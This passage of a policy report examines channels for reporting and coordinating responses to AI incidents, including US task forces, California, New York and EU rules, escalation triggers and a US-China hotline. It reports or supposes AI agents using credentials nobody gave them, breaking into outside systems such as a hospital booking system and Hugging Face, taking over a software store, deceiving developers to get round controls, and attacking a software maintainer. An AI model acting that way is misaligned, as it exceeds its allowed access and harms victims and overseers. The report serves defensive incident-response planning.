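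According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans to create a community of people who manage AI incidents, with workshops and tabletop exercises, and to study what AI incident reports should contain. A separate task group would bring together organisations that build and test highly capable agents. These groups could develop the agreements that a response channel needs, but NIST has not described them as channels for live incidents.

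### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public, and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office.

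The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first formal meeting. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) links the 120 days to the task force's creation on 4 October. If the period began then, it would end on 1 February.

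Michael is responsible for designing the system developers will use to report incidents. The system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its remit is wider than that of the October guidance, since it covers cases where criminals trick a model into helping with a cyberattack.

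At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (CNA). It is unclear who would receive the reports, whether officials would be on call at night, and whether they would send warnings back to developers and victims. Clayton has described the aim as a process that lets companies and agencies identify harm and coordinate their responses. Michael's design will be a response channel if it achieves that, but it will only give Washington another way to collect reports if all developers have to do is file a form.

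### Is prompt disclosure now required in the US?

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications on 9 October, the task force issued a statement worded like an order. The task force said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the administration was now imposing a requirement on all AI companies, but that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce it or what penalties companies would face.

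The statement does not cite any law that creates the duty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with leading AI companies, apparently the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes that accord as voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding". A voluntary agreement among six companies cannot create a legal duty for other companies.

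The task force's later actions also suggest that the statement did not settle the matter. At its first formal meeting, six days later, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules. On 17 October Clayton was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. In mid-November IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had not announced any mandatory requirements. By then the task force was also considering incentives, including the liability relief that Geller covers in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*.

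On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review their compliance.

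None of these dated commitments covers incident reporting, and the pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The new monitoring teams might help developers notice incidents sooner, but the companies have not promised that those teams will answer calls from victims.

The October statement is therefore a political demand. It does not by itself legally require developers to report, and it specifies no penalty, but a developer that concealed a serious incident would still be taking a considerable risk. One of the task force's leaders heads the FTC, which can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices. According to Gold's CNN report on the clearinghouse, the administration has also imposed an export ban on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model.

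### Legal duties in California, New York and the EU

California has a binding reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

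The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control or theft of a model if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. None of the three incidents in 2026 is known to have injured anyone. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI's agents met the deception test, but this is far from obvious.

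California chose a promising recipient for reports, because its Office of Emergency Services runs a warning centre that operates day and night, but it is unclear whether reports about AI go to that centre. The law requires the office to review developers' reports and allows it to forward them to other parts of government, including federal agencies, but does not require it to help contain an incident.

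New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. If this law and California's had covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented by 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by about 15 August and to California by 27 August at the latest. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September. The state reports would have reached the Australian government only if someone in New York or California had passed them on.

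The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, gives more exact deadlines. They run from the moment a developer learns that its model was involved:

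| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A company can therefore send what it knows first and correct it later. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta has refused, but the Act still applies to it.

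The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This gap matters because the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents all happened during tests. If a test used a model that was not yet on sale, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report. Like California's law, the Act also sets out what the developer must send in much more detail than what the authority must do for a victim during an incident.

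### The UK and the unfinished US centre

At the start of 2026 the UK had no law requiring developers of advanced AI to report incidents. Its AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary arrangements with developers, and victims of serious cyberattacks can report them to the National Cyber Security Centre. A bill introduced in November 2025 would require providers of essential services and some technology companies to give initial notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The bill covers the security of these organisations' own systems, so a developer whose agent attacks somebody else would not necessarily have to report the attack.

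In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan* called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, that could have combined several of these functions. Organisations in one sector use ISACs to exchange threat information, and banks and electricity companies have had them for years. The AI-ISAC would have spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It is unclear what became of the proposal. Gold Eagle now does some related work, but it handles flaws rather than the wider exchange the plan described.

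### Who would help at 02:10?

If the engineer in the hospital case called today, the JCDC would be the best existing channel. CISA's staff could check the report, look for other victims and help them defend their systems. Gold Eagle could help repair any software flaw the agent had used. Other developers could learn through the Frontier Model Forum that their own agents might do the same thing. The state, EU and NIST reports could wait until morning, unless patients were in immediate danger.

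But none of these channels lets the developer, cloud provider, hospital and health authority decide together when to cancel the credentials. A developer that followed every rule might send half a dozen reports, and the hospital might still get no help before 08:00.

The table compares the channels as they stood in early December 2026. "Unclear" in the night staffing column means the host has not publicly promised to answer at all hours.

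| Channel and host | Who takes part | What it carries | Both ways? | Staffed at all hours? | After a message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC (CISA) | Companies, US agencies and foreign partners; others may write in | Cyber incidents and flaws involving AI | Yes | Unclear for the JCDC inbox; CISA has a 24-hour operations centre | CISA checks it, warns others and can coordinate a response |
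| Gold Eagle (Treasury, CISA, Pentagon) | AI and cybersecurity companies, infrastructure operators | Software flaws | Yes | Unclear | Staff check the flaw, open a case and help to organise repairs |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Yes, among members | Unclear | Members may use it for nine safety and security purposes |
| Voluntary reports (NIST and NSA) | Mainly organisations that train or test AI agents | Control incidents and near-misses | Mostly one-way | Unclear | Unclear; mainly useful for learning |
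| Super Intelligence Force system (host undecided) | AI developers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | Undecided | Undecided | Still under design |
| SB 53 (California Office of Emergency Services) | Developers of the largest models; the public may also report | Critical safety incidents | One-way | Unclear for AI reports; the office has a 24-hour warning centre | The office reviews it and may forward it |
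| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety incidents | One-way | Unclear | A new state office will oversee developers |
| AI Act and code (EU AI Office) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Mostly one-way, with required updates | Unclear | The AI Office can investigate and enforce the rules |
| AI-ISAC (US Homeland Security), proposed in 2025 | Critical infrastructure sectors | AI security threats | Intended to be | Undecided | Status of the proposal unclear |

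## When should the channel open, and when should other governments be told?

At 02:10 the engineer in the hospital case has to decide whether to wake people at other companies. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement on 27 June, when they found agents using a software store as a message board and advised that the test could continue. A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that opens the channel or raises the level of response. With good triggers, the engineer only has to check whether a condition holds. Governments also need triggers to decide when to warn one another.

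### Why agree on triggers beforehand?

In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that no clear threshold existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. US agencies, California and the EU have since defined several kinds of AI incident, but mainly to settle what developers should report and by when. An engineer who has to decide whether to phone a hospital that night can't get the answer from a rule that gives the developer 15 days to write to a state office.

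The people who see the first evidence also have reasons to wait. The engineer would have to interrupt colleagues' work and admit a failure to outsiders, perhaps over a false alarm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers are almost the only ones who can see the early signs of most AI incidents, and that they have the least institutional incentive to report them. The paper uses this to argue for mandatory reporting. It is also a reason to agree on triggers in advance, because the engineer needs less courage to follow an agreed rule at 02:10 than to raise an alarm on their own judgement.

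Organisations may also hold back because they don't know what the others will do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to prevent a climate disaster. When players don't know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to give less. Mengesha argues that AI companies and governments face the same problem, since they disagree about acceptable risk and cannot see one another's plans. The comparison is loose, because a hospital with an intruder in its systems has a strong reason to act whatever the others do. It fits better for the cloud provider, who may hesitate to cut off a paying customer if it doubts that the developer has stopped the agent.

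### Exchanging if-then plans

Some developers already have internal triggers. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels all require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Mengesha objects that these policies concentrate on prevention inside one company. If prevention fails, the companies, agencies and infrastructure operators involved may be discussing their responses for the first time.

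Mengesha therefore proposes that they exchange "if-then" plans. Each plan would state what signal the organisation would act on, what it would do, what resources it would commit, and how it would get from the signal to the decision. A public authority would keep the plans in a Scenario Response Registry and compare them to look for gaps and conflicts. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Companies with good plans could get access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred.

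Three invented plans for the hospital case show what such a comparison could reveal.

| Organisation | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An agent uses a credential that nobody gave it | Stop every agent in the test within 10 minutes; call the cloud provider and the affected organisation |
| Cloud provider | A developer reports a misused credential | Cancel it within 15 minutes |
| Hospital group | Someone reports an intruder in the booking system | Print the morning's appointments, which takes 40 minutes, then take the system offline |

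Each plan is sensible on its own, but if the hospital's staff use the same credentials as the agent and both calls come at once, the provider will cut the staff off 25 minutes before they finish printing. If the two organisations had compared plans beforehand, the provider might have agreed to block the agent's connection first and cancel the credentials later.

The registry is only a proposal, and the bonds could lead companies to write vague triggers, because a company that missed its own trigger could lose money. Leaked plans could also show an attacker how to stay below the thresholds or provoke a shutdown. But members of a channel could start exchanging plans for three or four scenarios without bonds or a new authority. Mengesha suggests that openness without legal commitments may be enough to improve coordination substantially.

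### Harm, warning signs and failed safety claims

Most existing legal duties apply only after harm has occurred. If the hospital group's channel used such a trigger, its opening time would depend on what counted as harm. If unauthorised access to patients' records was enough, the channel could open at 02:10. If a patient had to be affected, it would open some time after 08:00, when people arrived for appointments that no longer existed. Under California's definition, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, the channel might never open.

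Gomez and colleagues object that a developer may see a dangerous event but never see the harm, because it happens in someone else's systems. They would escalate before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences. The hospital case clearly meets the conditions about time and visibility. The engineer cannot yet judge how likely severe harm is, which is a good reason to call the hospital.

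A trigger can instead be a dangerous capability or a warning sign. A capability trigger might apply when testing shows that a model can break into well-defended systems. In the hospital case, that could have opened the channel days or weeks earlier, giving people time to discuss in the daytime whether the test was safe to run. A warning sign is something an agent does, such as using a credential that nobody gave it. In the hospital case, this trigger would have opened the channel at 02:10, or earlier if a monitoring tool had flagged the agent's first use of the credentials. In July, a warning-sign trigger could have opened a channel when OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of their software store, six days before the first intrusion at Hugging Face. The drawback is that many warning signs lead to nothing.

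The researcher Alejandro Ortega has proposed defining an AI incident as an event that invalidates part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the hospital case, the developer's safety case might have claimed that agents in this evaluation cannot log in to outside systems. The log would disprove that claim as soon as it showed a login to the booking system, so the channel would open at 02:10, even if nobody yet knew whether the agent had changed a record or whether someone had instructed it.

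However, the developer writes the claims and may make them too vague to be useful. Hardly any event would disprove "The agent is unlikely to cause significant harm", for example. A developer that writes no safety case for its internal tests has no claims to invalidate. Outsiders also may not know what the developer claimed. In July, Hugging Face's staff did not even know whose agent had attacked them.

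| Trigger | When it opens the channel in the hospital case | Who is likely to see it first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | 02:10 if access to records counts; after 08:00 if a patient must be affected | Hospital group | Often too late |
| Dangerous capability or warning sign | Before the test for a capability; 02:10 or slightly earlier for the misused credentials | Developer, sometimes the cloud provider | Many false alarms |
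| Failed safety claim | 02:10, when the engineer sees the login | Developer | Only as good as the written claim |

Since the members see different evidence, any one of these triggers should be enough to open the channel. A victim should be able to open it after an unexplained intrusion, even if it knows nothing about the model responsible.

### Missed incidents and false alarms

A more sensitive trigger catches more real incidents but also opens the channel unnecessarily more often. Suppose a group of developers sees 1,000 unusual events a year, of which 10 are incidents that need outside help. A trigger that requires confirmed harm catches 4 of the 10 in time and raises 1 false alarm. A trigger based on warning signs catches 9 but raises 99 false alarms. Suppose also that each missed incident causes $1 million in avoidable damage and each false alarm costs $20,000 in staff time and interrupted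 work.

| Trigger | Real incidents caught | Missed | False alarms | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm | 4 | 6 | 1 | $6.02 million |
| Warning sign | 9 | 1 | 99 | $2.98 million |
| Warning sign, with a quick check before the full call | 9 | 1 | 9 | $1.29 million |

The warning-sign trigger catches 5 more incidents than the harm trigger but raises 98 more false alarms. It is worth having if missing an incident is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm (98 divided by 5). The figures used here make it 50 times as bad. But only 1 call in 12 would be real, and people who lose sleep over false alarms may be slow to answer the next call. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards.

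The last row adds a short check by two duty officers, at $1,000 for each of the 108 alerts. The officers are assumed to dismiss 90 of the 99 false alarms and no real incidents. Even if they wrongly dismissed one real incident, the total would be about $2.29 million, still less than without the check. The numbers are invented, but quick checks make sense whenever they are cheap and reasonably accurate.

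### Watch, consult, joint response, stand down

The channel could have levels, so that a weak signal brings in two people and a strong one brings in everyone who can help.

| Level | What members do | Example of a trigger | Who may declare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Duty officers at one member and the host check the signal and preserve evidence | An agent uses a credential that nobody gave it | Any member's duty officer |
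| Consult | Organisations that may be affected join a call and compare evidence | The agent has reached another organisation's system | Any member's duty officer |
| Joint response | Members carry out their if-then plans in an agreed order and report at fixed times | Altered records, a second victim or a danger to life | Any affected organisation, or the host at another member's request |
| Stand down | Members end the emergency work and keep the evidence for a review | The agent and any copies have stopped, the credentials are dead, and the victims have checked their systems | The developer and the affected organisations together, with the host's agreement |

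In the hospital case, the engineer would declare a watch at 02:10 and move to consult within minutes, because the log already shows that the agent got into the booking system. The hospital group could declare a joint response once its staff found an altered appointment. The host could also declare one if the cloud provider saw the same credentials being used in another customer's systems.

One duty officer can raise the alarm, but several organisations must agree to end the response. A mistaken call wastes part of a night, whereas ending the response too early can leave an agent active in somebody's network. The rules also have to cover cases where nobody answers. If nobody at the hospital group responds within 15 minutes, for example, the host should raise the alert level and try other ways to reach them. A watch could expire after a day unless someone renews it, so that old alerts do not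 pile up.

No level should give one member control of another's systems. The cloud provider would still cancel its own credentials, and the hospital group would still decide whether to open its clinics. Members would need common severity labels to agree that an incident had worsened, but a duty officer should not have to choose a label before calling.

### A test of escalation rules

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a set of triggers would pick out the incidents that concern more than one country. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and rules in fields such as health and finance, then reduced them to eight. These cover whether AI caused the event, whether the law excludes it, whether it needs immediate escalation, whether it is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether it was a near-miss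 with wider implications.

An incident is checked against the criteria in order and classified as "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer help) or "discard" (no international response). For ten documented incidents, the team asked at which step each would have escalated and on what evidence, then varied the details to see which changes would alter the answer.

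Five incidents came out as "escalate":

- Chinese-linked state hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage.
- Users of the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour.
- Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm.
- Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news.
- A Russian network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in material used to train chatbots.

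The team classified an exposed database of access tokens and a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer as "alerts". It discarded an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. The tests showed four ways in which rules such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 can miss incidents. They often apply only once harm is confirmed. They treat each incident separately, so many small events with one cause can go unnoticed. Some of their thresholds are hard to apply. For example, a developer would have to detect an infringement of fundamental rights in its own data. Finally, they are designed for distinct events, so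 they can miss harms that continue for months without a clear beginning.

The EU's rules for digital incidents in finance address the second problem by making firms add together related incidents with the same root cause. If two hundred of the cloud provider's customers each noticed one odd login, each might think it too minor to report, but the provider could see that the logins were related.

Continuing harms need a different kind of trigger. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger based on whether such harm exists would always be on. Gomez and colleagues would instead set a normal range and raise an alarm when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. An emergency channel would then open for a sudden jump, and regulators would handle the long-term problem.

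Ten incidents are a small sample, and the team acknowledges that other assessors might judge them differently. Neither the Grok images nor the harm to chatbot users reached level 4 of 5, the threshold for escalation, in any single category of harm. The team escalated both only because of their combined effect, which it had to judge for itself because its severity scale has no rule for combining categories.

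Under the framework, "loss of developer control" triggers immediate escalation, but the phrase can be read in two ways. If it covers any agent that exceeds its limits, the hospital case would be an international matter at 02:10, even if everyone involved was in the same country. If it covers only agents that the developer can no longer stop, the case might be only an alert. The team treated the coding agent's attack on the maintainer as an example of loss of control but gave it only an alert, which suggests the narrower meaning.

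### What the United States and China agreed

A foreign government needs a warning if organisations in its country may be victims, or if it might mistake an AI agent's actions for an attack. The developer should also call any possible victims directly, since messages between governments take time. Mistaking an agent's actions for an attack is mainly a problem between rival governments, and it often involves military systems, which AI laws tend to exclude.

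Shortly before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Both took part in a long-running US-China dialogue on AI and national security. The Straits Times reported their warning in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

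Sisson argued that only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. Crossing one of Jiang's red lines could also trigger use of the channel. For example, if an American AI agent entered a Chinese nuclear command network, Washington would have to call Beijing at once, even if it did not yet know the cause.

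On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only a discussion of AI. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Reuters report, adds that warnings could cover rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and autonomous actions that the other country might mistake for an attack.

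Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed this the next day in almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

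The commitment is modest. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification, and compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures. These were voluntary steps that rivals took to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

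On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the official text of the speech. This sounds narrower than the September proposal. It does not obviously cover an agent of unknown origin, like the one Hugging Face faced in July. It is also unclear whether China would have to give notice if a criminal in a third country misused a Chinese model whose weights are public.

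A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after a warning. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

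The governments planned another round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether the talks took place or settled any of these points. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that month that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

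It is also uncertain who will run the channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Trade officials can negotiate an agreement, but they are an odd choice to answer a call about a nuclear command network, and a trade dispute could interrupt their contacts. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. They have not explained how the military line would connect to the AI channel.

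Governments can share only what they know, even through a well-staffed channel. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in the US and China do not currently supply the information the channel would need. The US still has no specific federal reporting duty. China's government has broad power over its companies, but several agencies share AI oversight, and none is a specialised centre like the American CAISSI. If a developer waits weeks before telling anyone, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, officials in Washington may have nothing to pass on.

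### Older duties to notify: nuclear accidents and disease

Governments already have rules for warning one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the explosion until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, cover outbreaks and other threats to public health.

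| | Nuclear convention | International Health Regulations | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release that may cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety | Any case of a few listed diseases; for other events, "yes" to at least two of four questions | "Serious" incidents, not publicly defined |
| Who decides whether to notify | The country responsible for the facility or activity | The country where the event happens, though the World Health Organization (WHO) can ask about reports from elsewhere | Apparently the country whose model is involved |
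| Deadline | Immediately | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | "Prompt" |
| Contact points | Available at all times | Available at all times | Not announced |
| Who receives the notice | Countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency | WHO | The other government |

The health rules have the more useful trigger. One case of a listed disease, such as smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza, is enough to require notification. For anything else, officials ask whether the event has a serious impact, is unusual, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They can also consult WHO when they are unsure, which resembles the "consult" level above. An AI version could have a short list of events that always require a call, such as an agent entering a nuclear command network or copying itself beyond its developer's control, and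 a few plain questions for assessing other events.

The nuclear convention leaves more to the judgement of the country where the accident happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, but no country gave notice of an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals in Russia and named the Mayak nuclear complex as the most likely source. Russia denied responsibility. The levels in the rest of Europe were too low to threaten health, so a government could argue that the duty to notify never applied. An AI agreement that covers only "serious" incidents would allow the same argument.

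The health rules have produced fast warnings, but giving a prompt warning can harm the country that gives it. South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021. Two days later WHO named it Omicron and classified it as a variant of concern, which gave other countries time to prepare. Many banned travel from southern Africa within days, against WHO's advice. A government that reports a dangerous AI agent might similarly expect other countries to ban its companies' models. The United States and China could promise that a prompt warning will not by itself lead to sanctions, but they have not mentioned such a promise in their public statements on the channel.

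## What must organisations share to understand one another's messages?

Under an agreed trigger, the hospital group's duty officer gets a call at 02:10, but the call helps only if the officer understands it and can act on it. Fire, police and ambulance services have struggled with this problem for decades, and in the US they work on it through SAFECOM, a programme run by CISA. A CISA official told Federal News Network that SAFECOM defines interoperability as the ability to share emergency information seamlessly, on demand, when needed and authorised.

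CISA's *Interoperability Continuum* (2021) divides interoperability into five elements and describes how agencies progress in each, from working alone to cooperating routinely. The last column of the table below applies the elements to AI incidents.

| Element | Least developed | Most developed | For AI developers and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Agencies work independently | Standing bodies with formal agreements at every level of government | A group of developers, cloud providers, agencies and likely victims that settles the terms, the forms and who pays |
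| Operating procedures | Each agency keeps its own | Shared procedures that fit the national system for managing incidents | Written steps for the night shift, which the other members have read |
| Technology | Swapping files or radios | Two-way exchange based on open standards | Messages that each member's own software can read, plus a telephone line |
| Training and exercises | A general introduction to the equipment | Regular exercises across a whole region | Joint practice for the people who work at night, including deputies |
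| Usage | Planned events only | Daily use | Routine warnings sent through the channel, so that staff already know how it works |

The CISA official said that four of the five elements, "or 80%" of the challenge, concern people. That percentage is only a count of headings, but the elements do depend on one another. In CISA's example, a fire service that buys radios safe to use in chemical plants then has to rewrite its procedures and retrain its crews. Likewise, a form field for the number of similar agents running is useless if the engineer on night duty has no way to find that number.

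### The radio failures of 11 September 2001

The responders at the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 had plenty of equipment, but they did not all share a radio channel. At 9:00, three minutes before the second plane hit, the Port Authority's police commander at the site ordered the whole complex evacuated. According to the 9/11 Commission, the order went out on a police channel that the deputy fire safety director in the South Tower could not hear. Port Authority officers arriving from some other commands had no shared frequencies, and the force had no written procedures for them.

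Compatible radios could have solved part of that problem, but other failures had nothing to do with compatibility. A fire chief overlooked the second button on a device that carried radio signals up the buildings and wrongly concluded that it wasn't working, according to The Vindicator's *SEPT. 11 COMMISSION Report cites flawed communications*. Emergency telephone operators could hear the people trapped upstairs, but nobody had told the operators that helicopters would not rescue anyone from the roof. They advised callers in the South Tower to stay put, although the Commission found that one stairwell may have been passable.

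After the South Tower fell, commanders ordered firefighters out of the North Tower. Many never heard the order because their channel was overloaded, they were on a different one, or they had come without radios. CBS News reported that some who did hear it were slow to leave, perhaps because it did not mention that the South Tower had collapsed. A message asking the hospital group to "please check your booking system" would have the same fault, because it would not tell the duty officer why the check was urgent.

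### Contacts and named deputies

US emergency services keep field operations guides, which list contacts, shared equipment and how to activate it. An AI channel could have a similar guide of a few pages. It would list each member's role, a phone number that somebody answers at night, a named deputy, and what each person may authorise.

The last item is easy to forget. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, includes a sample chart of responsibilities in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The chart makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while an engineer does the work. If the commander is asleep and the deputy has no authority, the engineer can reach somebody and still be unable to stop the test. All the roles in the chart belong to a single organisation, so a shared channel would need to add decision-makers from the cloud provider and the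 victim.

Contact lists go out of date quickly, so the host could call every number once a month at an unannounced time and follow up with the members who don't answer.

### Common terms

When Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in 2018, the entries had no obvious name. "Accidents" and "failures" left out intended harm, "vulnerabilities" and "threats" were not events, and "crashes" was too specific. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recounts that he settled on "incidents", but he now advises people to say which kind they mean, such as a security, safety or misuse incident.

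That advice is sound because even careful definitions leave gaps. At 02:10 the hospital case might fit neither of the two categories that Raunak and Cihon proposed. The first covers only threats to an AI system or to systems that it enables or creates, and the booking system doesn't depend on the developer's agent. The second requires harm, and nobody yet knows of any, unless opening the records counts as harm. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) instead sorted cases by whether AI was the target, a deceiver or a "force-multiplier" for one of the sides.

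In November, NIST summarised its May workshop in Internal Report 8621. Participants had asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. Members of a channel need not wait for a complete classification, since responders can manage for a night without knowing an incident's proper category. They do need to agree on the few words that lead directly to action:

- **Stopped:** the agent can take no further actions, and the developer has kept its memory and files.
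- **Cut off:** the organisations concerned have cancelled every credential the agent is known to have used and closed any open sessions.
- **Contained:** the agent is stopped and cut off, and its developer has checked for copies and for similar agents doing the same thing.

With these definitions, the engineer could truthfully report at 02:20 that the agent was stopped, and the hospital group would know that it was not yet contained.

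### Severity scales

People can misread numbers even more easily than words. The US government's scale for cyber incidents runs from level 0 up to level 5, an emergency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses the opposite order, from category 6, a localised incident, up to category 1, a national emergency. A British officer who heard an American colleague describe a "level 1" incident could call for a national emergency response to something minor.

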